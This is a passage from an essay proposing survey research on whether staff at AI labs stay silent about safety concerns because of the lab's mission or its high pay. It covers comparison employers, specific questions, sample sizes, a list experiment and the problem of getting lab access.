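Researchers could test the second premise with confidential surveys, provided they compared the labs with other employers. A university team should run them, because employees may not trust a survey that, like ConsultancyCo's, goes to their own directors.

The comparison should separate the effects of mission from those of money. A trading firm pays as well as a lab but doesn't claim to save people, while an AI safety nonprofit has the mission without the high pay. An ordinary software company has neither. If people at the labs and the nonprofit kept quiet about the same things, and people at the trading firm didn't, the mission would be the more likely cause. If the labs instead resembled the trading firm, the more likely cause would be money.

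The survey could use Edmondson's seven questions about psychological safety, but these ask about a person's team in general. It should also ask how safe employees would feel saying four more specific things:

- this code has a serious fault;
- the next release is too early;
- the chief executive is wrong about something important;
- the company shouldn't build its next model.

If the narrower version of the premise is right, staff at a mission-driven lab will be as willing as anyone to say the first two and noticeably less willing to say the last. The survey should also ask what employees privately believe and what they think their colleagues believe. If 40% of a lab's staff privately doubt the strategy but everyone guesses that only 5% do, the lab has a problem that its Slack messages would not reveal.

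Detecting a modest difference between two companies, about 0.3 standard deviations, normally takes around 175 people from each. Members of a team tend to give similar answers, so researchers would need perhaps twice that many. This is feasible at a lab with thousands of employees but not at a small nonprofit, so they would need to combine several nonprofits. They would want several companies of each kind anyway, since a single trading firm might be unusual for reasons unrelated to pay.

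Some employees won't admit, even in a confidential survey, that they kept quiet about a safety concern. Researchers can get around this with a list experiment. Half the staff see four harmless statements and report only how many are true of them. The other half see the same four plus "I have kept quiet about a safety concern in the past year". If the first group averages 1.9 and the second 2.1, the estimate is that about 20% of staff have kept quiet, and no individual has had to admit it. With 500 people in each half, that estimate could easily be wrong by 12 percentage points.

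Following the same people over time would help to show cause. If new hires became less willing to question the mission during their first year, while those at the trading firm didn't, the lab's culture would probably be responsible. If they were already unwilling when they arrived, the cause would probably be the lab's hiring. Researchers should also check how often a concern changed a decision, because employees could say in a survey that they speak freely even if nobody acts on what they say.

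The labs might refuse to allow the survey, understandably, because a plaintiff could ask a court for the results. Anthropic already lets outside evaluators work inside the company, though, so it would struggle to justify stopping them from handing out a questionnaire. Researchers could still run a weaker survey without the labs' permission. Zeki used public information to identify 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies, and a team could write to a random sample of such people, including some who had left. Many wouldn't reply, and the most frightened would be among the least likely to.
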